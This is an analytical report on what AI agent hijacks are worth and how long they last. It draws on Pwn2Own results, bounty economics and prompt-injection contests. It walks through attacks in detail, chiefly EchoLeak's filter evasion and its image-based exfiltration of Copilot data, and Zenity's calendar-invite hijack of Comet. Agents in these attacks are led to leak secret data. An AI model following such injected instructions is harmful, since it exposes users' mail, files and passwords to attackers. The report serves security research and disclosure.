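### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

In the Pwn2Own contests, researchers attack current products on stage within a time limit. Trend Micro runs the contests through the Zero Day Initiative, its programme for buying security flaws. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) introduced a category for coding agents, which read a project's files, write code and run commands on a programmer's computer.

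To win, a contestant had to exploit a flaw in the agent while it was doing a common task, using something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository. The rules excluded jailbreaks and model outputs that cross no security boundary. They also excluded attacks on agents running in modes that skip permission requests, though such attacks would be useful to a real attacker.

Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin earned $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days over three days in May. The daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) include 11 attempts on coding agents. Five won with new flaws. Another five worked but involved a collision, meaning that the maker or an earlier contestant already knew of at least one flaw. One failed because the contestant could not get an exploit for OpenAI's Codex working in time.

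| Product | Attempts | Failures | Wins with new flaws | Collisions | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | $45,000 |
| All coding agents | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 | $205,000 |

The published prizes for the third day add up to $10,000 less than the official total implies, so one of these amounts may be slightly wrong.

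Later wins against the same product pay less. The first winning attack on Codex earned $40,000, while the second and third earned $20,000 each. The first win against Cursor earned $30,000 and the second $15,000. Three teams received $20,000 each for attacks on Claude Code that involved flaws someone already knew about.

The largest prizes went to attacks on older kinds of software. On the first day, Orange Tsai of the DEVCORE team earned $175,000 for escaping the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. He earned $200,000 the next day for taking full control of a Microsoft Exchange mail server, Childs reported. An attack on VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual computers on one machine, also earned $200,000.

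Some of these attacks earned more partly because they needed more flaws. The Edge attack combined four and earned about $44,000 per flaw, close to the $40,000 Compass Security earned for an attack on Codex with one. The Exchange attack combined three and earned about $67,000 per flaw. But the ESXi team won its $200,000 with a single type of memory error, so the number of flaws does not explain every large prize.

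The Codex prizes mostly show what harness exploits are worth. Compass Security exploited a type of flaw in which a program fails to neutralise control characters or other special sequences in its input. On the third day, according to Childs, Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs made Codex open many calculator programs, the usual proof that an attacker can run code on a machine.

TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who took part in the disclosures, traces the flaws in all three products to similar causes. The agents rely on common developer tools with powerful features that become dangerous when an agent uses them. They also ask users to approve risks that users may be unable to judge.

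The closest the contest came to pricing a pure prompt injection was a $50,000 bonus for making Microsoft's Copilot leak data or take an action. To earn it, a contestant also had to exploit an Office application. The daily results list no attempts on Office, so nobody won the bonus. This is weak evidence that hijacking Copilot is hard, because the need for an Office exploit may have put people off.

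### The same prize five months later

The Zero Day Initiative offered $40,000 for Codex again at its next contest, in Ireland in October 2026. *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Ikotas Labs broke Codex with a single argument injection flaw. Such a flaw lets outside text become an extra option on a command the program runs. For example, a file name that begins with a dash can change what the command does.

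The prize for Codex was close to one of the phone prizes. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists $50,000 for a remote attack on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and $300,000 for one on Google's Pixel 10. The rules let contestants attack phones through the web browser or a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, so an exploit did not have to be zero-click to qualify.

Pwn2Own contestants hacked the Samsung phone six times in the first two days. Three teams hacked the Pixel 10 on the last day and earned a combined $560,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). The contest offered up to $300,000 for an iPhone 17 exploit, but nobody entered one. A team with a working iPhone exploit could have sought more from Apple or a broker.

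### What the collisions can and cannot show

Half of the ten working attacks on coding agents in Berlin involved a flaw that somebody already knew about. The daily results show 33 completed attempts on all other products there, of which seven failed and 26 worked. Five of those 26 (19%) involved at least one known flaw. Attacks on coding agents therefore failed less often than attacks on other products, but those that worked were more likely to involve a known flaw.

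With only ten working attacks, the true collision share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If attacks on coding agents were no more likely to collide than attacks on other products, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 8% figure also assumes that the attempts were independent, but they weren't, because several teams studied the same products.

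A contest also cannot give a yearly rate of rediscovery like Ablon and Bogart's, because nobody knows how long the makers or other contestants had known about the flaws that collided in Berlin. The share of entries that collide depends on how many teams choose a product. If four teams bring the same flaw, the first wins and the other three collide, so the share is 75% from a single flaw.

Some collisions happen before the contest and never appear in the results. The organisers rejected one researcher's entry for Firefox, so he reported the flaw to Mozilla. Childs told Security Point Break (2026) that Mozilla's fix eliminated other Firefox entries.

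The results are more useful as evidence about exclusivity. All four attempts on Claude products ended in collisions, and TrendAI describes the flaws that the Claude Code teams found as similar. A broker who bought one of the Claude Code exploits the week before the contest might have paid for a flaw that Anthropic or another team already knew about. A buyer would therefore be unwise to pay much for sole rights to such a flaw.

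### Three explanations for the low prices

**The attacks may be easy to find.** The low failure rate and frequent collisions in Berlin support this, as do the phone prizes in Ireland. The prize for the Pixel 10 was six times that for the Galaxy S26, though both phones hold much the same kinds of data, so the organisers seem to set prizes more by difficulty than by the value of the data. But a sponsor could also have raised the Pixel prize, as Amazon did in Berlin for its own product, Firecracker.

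However, the contestants were specialists, and an attack that is easy for them may be hard for almost everyone else. The organisers also set the Berlin prizes before they had seen anyone attack a coding agent at the contest. The $40,000 prize for Codex in October is better evidence, because the organisers kept it unchanged after learning that this amount attracted working exploits.

Attacks on agents may expire quickly, but that cannot explain why an attack on Codex earned so much less than one on Edge. A short life would reduce what a spy pays, whereas a contest exploit has to work on only one day. If anything, the risk of a last-minute update should push prizes up, because contestants may lose weeks of work. TrendAI mentions this risk for Ollama, a frequently updated program for running AI models.

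A report of an attack that will soon stop working anyway saves OpenAI little, which could help explain its $7,500 bounty. But two of the Berlin collisions, one on Codex and one on Claude Code, used flaws the makers already knew about, and the exploits still worked on stage. At least some harness flaws therefore remain exploitable for a while after the maker learns of them.

**Makers may undervalue the attacks.** A bounty reflects the maker's losses, but users bear most of the harm from a hijack. If a thief gets Marta's letters from the bank, she and her clients lose money, while the maker of her assistant loses some reputation and perhaps a customer. Makers also don't have to outbid anyone while no broker is publicly competing for agent hijacks.

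For harness flaws, ease of discovery is the best-supported explanation, though the evidence comes from only two contests. There are no comparable contest results for prompt injections, for which the makers' incentives probably matter more.

### What a report is worth to the maker

A maker acting in its own financial interest should pay no more for a report than the report saves it. Suppose a hijack would cost users $2 million if an attacker used it, and a tenth of that would fall on the maker through repairs and lost customers. If there is a 20% chance that an attacker would use it before the maker found it unaided, the report saves the maker an expected $40,000 and saves everyone together an expected $400,000 or more. A $7,500 bounty would therefore be sensible for the maker but far too small from its users' point of view.

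A prompt injection report may save even less, because the maker can block the reported wording without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI's rules reflect this concern. For harms outside its listed categories, the company considers a reward if the flaw gives a direct path to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A harness flaw usually meets the second condition, since a programmer can fix it.

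Apple has stronger reasons to pay. It says mercenary spyware is the only system-level attack on iPhones that it has seen in real use, so one report of a full exploit chain could disable spyware that several governments use. It also sells phones partly on their security. But Apple says such chains cost millions of dollars to develop, so its basic $2 million reward might not cover that cost.

Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a similar chain. Matching a broker on every flaw would be expensive for Apple, because it would also have to pay more to people who would have reported anyway. If an AI company received 200 valid hijack reports a year, raising the reward from $7,500 to $100,000 would increase its annual bill from $1.5 million to $20 million. The extra money might attract few new finders. Oyama and colleagues cite Sridhar and Ng's analysis of more than 3,800 months of bounty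 programmes, which found that higher rewards brought in little additional work and concluded that researchers mainly have other motives.

Makers can compete with brokers in other ways. Apple's operating systems contain "target flags", hidden markers that a researcher can capture to prove how much control an exploit gives. Apple can check the proof automatically and pay before it has fixed the flaw, while sellers to brokers may wait months for their last instalment. Researchers who report flaws can also take public credit for them.

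Trend Micro, which runs the Zero Day Initiative, sells security products, so its incentive differs from the makers'. TrendAI (2026) explains that its teams develop protection for the company's customers while a maker prepares a patch. The initiative's prizes therefore partly reflect what early knowledge of a flaw is worth to a security company, and need not match the maker's losses.

### The flood of AI-written reports

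Language models have made it easy to find a possible flaw and even easier to write a convincing report about one that does not exist. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. In March 2026 it announced permanent bans for people who send large numbers of low-effort reports in the hope of being paid for a few.

Oyama and colleagues list further changes:

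- The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.
- Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, blocked reports from new researchers with no track record.
- Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports has earned a reward.
- Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.
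- GitHub has required a working demonstration of each flaw since May 2026.

Some of these rules hurt honest researchers. GitGuardian, which searches for leaked passwords and keys, found exposed private keys and reported them. The reviewers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which GitGuardian could have provided only by attacking the systems. The reviewers closed the reports without paying.

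In June 2026 Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day cooling-off period, but it did not pause its bounty. Apple said researchers can easily ask for a higher limit, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The company was also dealing with real flaws and had brought forward security updates in response to AI tools that find them.

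The cap stopped at least one serious report. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) describes how Bynario, a start-up with seven employees, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. Bynario had sent Apple five reports in 2026 when it hit the limit, so it could not submit an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted the company after the Financial Times took up the story.

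Pwn2Own had a similar problem when its Berlin contest filled up for the first time and closed registration early. Childs blamed AI tools, which researchers used to find flaws and to write their registration documents. At least some of the flaws were real. TrendAI's researcher reported that every team he asked had used a language model somewhere in its work, and that teams that used one to search for flaws got many false leads.

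*Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) announced a cap of 80 entries for the October contest. Contestants had to have already earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, though up to ten places were open to newcomers. The contest drew just over 60 entries, so the cap excluded nobody, but the earnings rule may have.

### Whether rejected researchers turn to brokers

The public cases give no sign that researchers turned to brokers. The rejected Firefox researcher went to Mozilla, and Bynario's story reached a newspaper. Other researchers rejected by the Berlin contest published exploits for Firefox, NVIDIA software and AI platforms, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026). But a researcher who sold an exploit would have kept quiet, so these cases don't rule out such sales.

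In a model by Oyama and colleagues, about 17 of the 26 experts who race attackers to find severe flaws leave when stricter platform rules make participation 36% more costly. Expected damage from attackers then rises from 8.6 to 12.2 in the model's arbitrary units.

A platform might not notice this harm, because the average researcher appears to be doing better. Each remaining expert has fewer rivals, so the chance of being first to a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The software maker also has fewer reports to read. If reading them is expensive enough, the maker benefits overall despite the extra damage, but makers with the most to lose from a breach are the least likely to benefit. The model leaves out the worthless reports that the rules were meant to stop, so it understates the rules' benefits.

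Oyama and colleagues hold the number of attackers at ten, so their model excludes any move from bounties to brokers. If two of the 17 researchers who leave became attackers instead, the same equations with 12 attackers show damage rising to 14.7 and only about one expert remaining, because the extra competition makes honest searching unprofitable for most of the others. The drop is this steep partly because the reward stays fixed and the starting values are assumed. Still, the result suggests that a few defections could do more harm than many researchers giving up.

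Oyama and colleagues justify the fixed number by citing evidence that criminal markets pay about as much as bounties or more and are slow to add new exploits, so a researcher would gain little by switching. This argument is less convincing for phone exploits, where a broker may offer several times Apple's reward. A broker also tests the exploit itself, so a newcomer whom a bounty platform rejects for lacking a track record may still be able to sell one.

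Brokers have long bought exploits like Bynario's Mac exploit. Someone who finds an agent hijack that works 30% of the time also has nothing to gain from OpenAI's bounty, but would first have to find a buyer.

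## What experiments show about how reliable and lasting agent hijacks are

Before paying for an agent hijack, a broker would want to know how often it works, which models it works on and how long it will keep working. Two public contests have recorded more than two million simulated attacks on agents, which provide plenty of evidence about reliability and some about transfer between models. Stockpiling depends on how long hijacks last, but researchers have measured very little about this.

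### What a buyer would measure

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. A hijack of Marta's assistant has a success rate of 30% if the attacker gets her letter from the bank in three of every ten attempts. The repeated-try rate is the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts.

The transfer rate of a collection of attacks is the share that also work on a model they were not written for. Survival is the share of the attacks' success rate that remains after the maker changes the model or its filters. If the same attacks succeed in 40% of attempts on the old version and 10% on the new one, survival is 25%.

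All of these measures depend on the agent's task and harness as well as on the attack. VentureBeat describes an attack that failed in all 200 attempts when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working as a coding agent, but succeeded on the first try 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a graphical screen. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a single success rate unless the seller also names the product and the task.

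### Why ten tries are rarely ten chances

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so the attacker has a 40% chance of at least one success. In general, for a success rate s and k attempts:

repeated-try rate = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Repeated attempts on an agent are often not independent, because whatever made the first one fail is still there for the second. Suppose another attack works half the time on one assistant in ten and never on the other nine. Its average success rate is also 5%, but ten attempts on a randomly chosen assistant succeed only about 10% of the time. Similarly, a filter that recognises an attack's text will probably block it on every attempt.

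In tests published in January 2025, CAISI staff tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised the figure to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two would have been enough to reach 80%. But some tasks were much harder than others, so extra attempts mostly repeated successes on the easy ones.

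The gap is even larger in the screen-control test of Opus 4.6. The success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level after about eight.

Repeated attempts also make discovery more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives this as one reason why real attackers have a harder time than the simulated ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 2% chance of exposing the attack, an attacker who continues until one or the other happens will succeed first 71% of the time. With a 0.5% chance of success and the same risk of exposure, that falls to 20%.

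Criminals can spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and at a 5% success rate this would hijack 50 assistants on average. But a spy who wants one particular person's mail has to keep targeting that person. Unreliable hijacks are therefore worth more to criminals than to the governments that pay the highest prices for phone exploits.

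A careful spy could practise on another agent before attacking the target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) separates attacks by whether the attacker has access to the target. In one setting, the attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and adjust the attack each time. In the other, the attacker reuses web pages perfected against a different agent and never queries the target. Someone who buys a hijack to use once is closer to the second situation, so a buyer should ask how the seller tested it.

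### What the public contests produced

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the larger of the two contests in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Many of these were direct attacks by the agent's own user rather than agent hijacks. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

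Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single query made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten queries the figure approached 100% for most models. These results apply to an attacker who starts with a library of attacks that have already worked somewhere, much as a broker's customer would.

The second contest, the one with more than 250,000 attempts that CAISI helped to analyse, defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then conceal it from the user in its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

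Many hijacks that triggered the harmful action failed to conceal it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action, its reply also met the contest's criteria for concealment about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5. A spy who needs an operation to stay secret for months would therefore value a hijack of Opus 4.5 much less, even if it reliably triggered the action.

The contest made attacks easier in other ways. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and the organisers had asked the model providers to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

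Dividing the prize money by the number of successful attacks gives about $2.80 per success in the first contest and $4.60 in the second. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of hijacking the strongest model, because contestants also competed for rank and practice, and most of the successes were against weaker models. But even against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, or about one in 200. If an attempt takes five minutes, a success takes about 17 hours of work, compared with the seven weeks or more that Ablon and Bogart estimate for a conventional exploit.

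Successful attacks also showed no sign of running out, since for every model their number rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the contest ended. But a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so a newcomer might need far more than 200 attempts.

### What happens when the attacker adapts to a defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which can give very misleading results. In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack already in a public collection hijacked the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for that model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat environments, which they weren't designed for.

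Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues used programs that propose an attack, score the result and improve the text over many rounds, and held a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

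Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

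These attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack, including a large computing budget and, when attacking filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same action again. An automated attacker beat MELON 76% of the time even without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time when it knew all the details. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every test.

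Adding a filter therefore often disables stored attack texts, but a skilled team can then write new ones that get past it.

### Results for models released in 2026

All the models in those studies are now old, and their successors do much better on tests with fixed attacks. Anthropic reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 contest attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success. The figures for Anthropic's Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 9.2% chance against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from any other company, and a 24% to 53% chance against most of the others.

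OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of hidden injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed fell from 32% to 2%. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model to resist injections, so attackers with different methods might succeed more often.

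Anthropic also had Gray Swan test its models with automated attackers that learn. Each attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios and was then tested on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. The filters in the last column inspect the results of the agent's tool calls before the model acts on them.

| Model | Success rate, earlier attacker | Success rate, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, filters on |
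|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The first two columns both show results for Opus 5, but Gray Swan had trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. That alone raised the success rate from 2.7% to 90.9%. Anthropic considers the second test far more permissive than real conditions, since no outsider can practise on the exact task. A well-funded buyer could come closer to those conditions than most by setting up a copy of the target's assistant and practising on it. A low success rate for fixed attacks in coding therefore does not mean that a determined attacker will fail.

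The same kind of attacker succeeded less often against agents that control a screen. Across 14 scenarios, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was handling the request in every successful attack by the stronger attacker on Fable 5.1, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. Because the filter sorts the requests, the two groups may not be equally dangerous. Still, a buyer of a Fable 5.1 hijack could find that it works only while Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8 in service.

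Newer models are not always harder to hijack, so an attack that fails on one model might work again on the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show similar setbacks.

Many products run on small, cheap models, which can be much easier to hijack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden injections, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average, with rates of 41.9% for a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so even the attacks it resisted may have left signs. A user whose assistant suddenly fails at a routine task may look for the reason.

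### Old attacks on newer models

In a few tests, researchers directly measured how attacks age by rerunning ones that had worked on earlier models against later models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. These worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, or about a third as often.

Contestants had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the attacks were tailored to the older model. That tailoring cannot explain the whole drop. At most 369 of the attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even if all of those had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again, the rest would still have worked on that model 36% of the time.

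An attack that worked once can also fail when repeated on an unchanged model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks from the spring 2025 contest still worked on the first try about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, released about ten months later in February 2026. Against Mythos Preview, whose system card came out in April, the first-try rate was 0.1%, and the success rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts. A companion summary, *Section 8*, reports a similar drop in a browser test, where attacks breached 80% of environments with Opus 4.6 and one of 148 with Mythos Preview.

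Someone who had stockpiled these attacks would have seen almost all of them stop working at once on any product that switched from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's browser test may be the most useful evidence, because the company keeps its 110 test environments out of training. Testers wrote the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic ran them on later models, with ten attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded in 2.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 2.1% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of them worked on these three models. Anthropic's table has no row for Opus 4.7, so readers can't calculate what share of the attacks that worked on it still work on later models. Of the 29 successes recorded for Fable 5.1, 20 were against the older Opus 4.8, which again suggests that hijacks last as long as the old models they work on stay in use.

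General techniques seem to outlast particular attack texts. In the 2025 contest, attackers commonly inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the model would treat a decision as already made. In the later contest, this method had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Most of the models in that contest had their reasoning turned off, so the method may work less well on models that reason before acting.

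Nearly all this evidence comes from attacks that developers could learn about. Attacks kept secret might have lasted longer. After the second contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models, and developers use such material. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It has also stopped using two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them.

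No study has tracked undisclosed hijacks of AI agents through successive versions of a model, the way Ablon and Bogart tracked BUSBY's exploits. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether anyone could stockpile such hijacks. Researchers could fill it by writing a set of attacks, withholding them from the model makers and rerunning them after every update. They would have to keep the provider from noticing the attacks in its logs, as a stockpiler would.

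### Whether transfer makes a hijack more valuable

Attacks that work on robust models tend to work on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on other models, and the success rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. A buyer could therefore pay for one attack that works on a robust model and use it on several companies' products, which is rarely possible with an iPhone exploit.

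However, an attack that works on four products can also be discovered through any of them. Suppose access to each product is worth $500,000 a year, the attack lasts an average of one year on each, and the discount rate is 10%. An attack on one product is worth up to about $450,000. If the attack stops working on each product independently, an attack on all four is worth four times as much, about $1.8 million. If discovery on one product ends its use on all four, the yearly benefit and the chance of loss both quadruple, and the attack is worth only about $490,000.

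The contest suggests the truth is somewhere in between. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, but not those on competitors' closed models. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States received all the attacks. An attack that one company knows about could therefore keep working against another, at least until someone publishes it.

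The value of exclusive rights to an attack depends on how often people find the same attack independently. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of near-identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios and found five. The largest group contained 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation. Each of the first four groups came from a single contestant, and the fifth came from nine. The contest had 464 people searching for three weeks, so this looks like evidence that the most versatile attacks are scarce.

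But the analysis grouped attacks by their wording, so two people who had the same idea and worded it differently would count as separate finders. Strategies were shared much more widely than wordings. Contestants imitated the model's reasoning in 13,878 submissions, and many of the other strategies were already well known. A seller could honestly promise that nobody else has a particular text, but hardly that the idea behind it is exclusive.

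Exclusive rights would be worth most for attacks on the hardest targets. Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. None of the 464 contestants submitted an attack that worked on Opus 4.5 in the other 24 scenarios, so a buyer who needed one might have paid a specialist to write it.

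## How publicly disclosed agent hijacks worked and how fast they were fixed

Security firms that find a way to hijack an agent usually report it to the product's maker, wait for a fix and then publish an account with dates. The time between the report and the fix is a rough guide to how long a buyer could have used the attack if the firm had sold it instead.

### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

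EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions from their email and files. Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how each step of the attack got past a different safeguard.

The attacker first sent an employee an ordinary-looking email, which Copilot did nothing with on arrival. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the user's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the email had to match a likely question. According to Willison, Aim filled the email with sections that opened like guides to common office topics, such as onboarding or leave, and put the hostile instructions in each one. An employee who later asked about leave could cause Copilot to add the email to the prompt.

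Microsoft's filter checked incoming text for prompt injections. Aim got past it by writing the instructions as if to the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. The email also asked the recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not mention the email.

The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information available and add it to the end of a web address. Copilot could not send email itself, but anyone who runs a web server can see every address that browsers request from it. Microsoft used a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the two ways to make a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot writes in. It missed the one that puts the address on a separate line. The attacker could therefore get a working link into the answer, but the victim still had to click it.

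Images removed the need for a click, because a browser fetches them automatically, and the filter had the same gap for images as for links. Microsoft let the browser load images only from approved domains, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request to the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

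The victim never had to open the email, but unlike a zero-click attack on a phone, this attack could not start until the victim asked Copilot something.

Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April, and in May it deployed a full fix on its own servers. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity and told customers they did not need to act, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from outside content. Those changes block the routes the attack used to send data out, but they do not stop a well-worded email from influencing the model.

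### Hijacks through a link and a calendar invitation

*SearchLeak*, which the security firm Varonis published in June 2026, describes an attack on the search page of the business version of Copilot. The attack chained three flaws and needed one click on a genuine microsoft.com link.

A web address can carry a search query, and Copilot treated the query in this link as instructions. In the demonstration, those instructions made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into an image address. Subject lines often contain login codes. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before Microsoft converted the finished answer into harmless plain text. As in EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service passed the request on, in this case Bing, whose image search fetches any picture address a user supplies.

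The security firm Zenity uses the name PleaseFix for a family of attacks on agentic browsers, which are web browsers with an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one such attack on Perplexity's Comet. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation to a job interview. The invitation contained the interview details, a long run of blank lines, and then a fake button and text in the format Comet used for its own internal reminders.

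When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed the fake button to the attacker's website. The instructions there were in Hebrew because Zenity had found that another language got past the safeguards more easily. They presented the next steps as a treasure hunt. The agent opened folders on the user's computer, found a file of passwords, put its contents into a web address and then visited that address.

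Zenity prepared the attack using two of its own Google accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim. It revised the invitation until it worked with many ordinary requests, and then expected it to succeed against a real target in a single attempt. Zenity calls this testing noisy, so the browser's maker might notice it.

Perplexity fixed the problem by blocking the agent from opening local files, whatever its instructions. But the same kind of invitation could also make the agent misuse an unlocked 1Password extension and take over all the victim's stored passwords. According to The Decoder, some protections against the attacks Zenity reported still require users to change settings.

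Zenity demonstrated related attacks on four other products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge with Copilot. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes how one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the victim's Gmail and share their whole Google Drive, even in the mode where it should ask before acting. Zenity quotes its co-founder, Michael Bargury, as saying of the PleaseFix attacks, "This is not a bug", and calling the weakness inherent in agents. Zenity has a commercial interest in that view because it sells protection for agents, but the attacks worked on five browsers, which suggests that the problem is not one firm's programming mistake.

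### Two OpenClaw attacks, only one of them patchable

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers or servers and control through apps such as WhatsApp. In June 2026 two security firms published attacks on it that differ in what a programmer could do about them.

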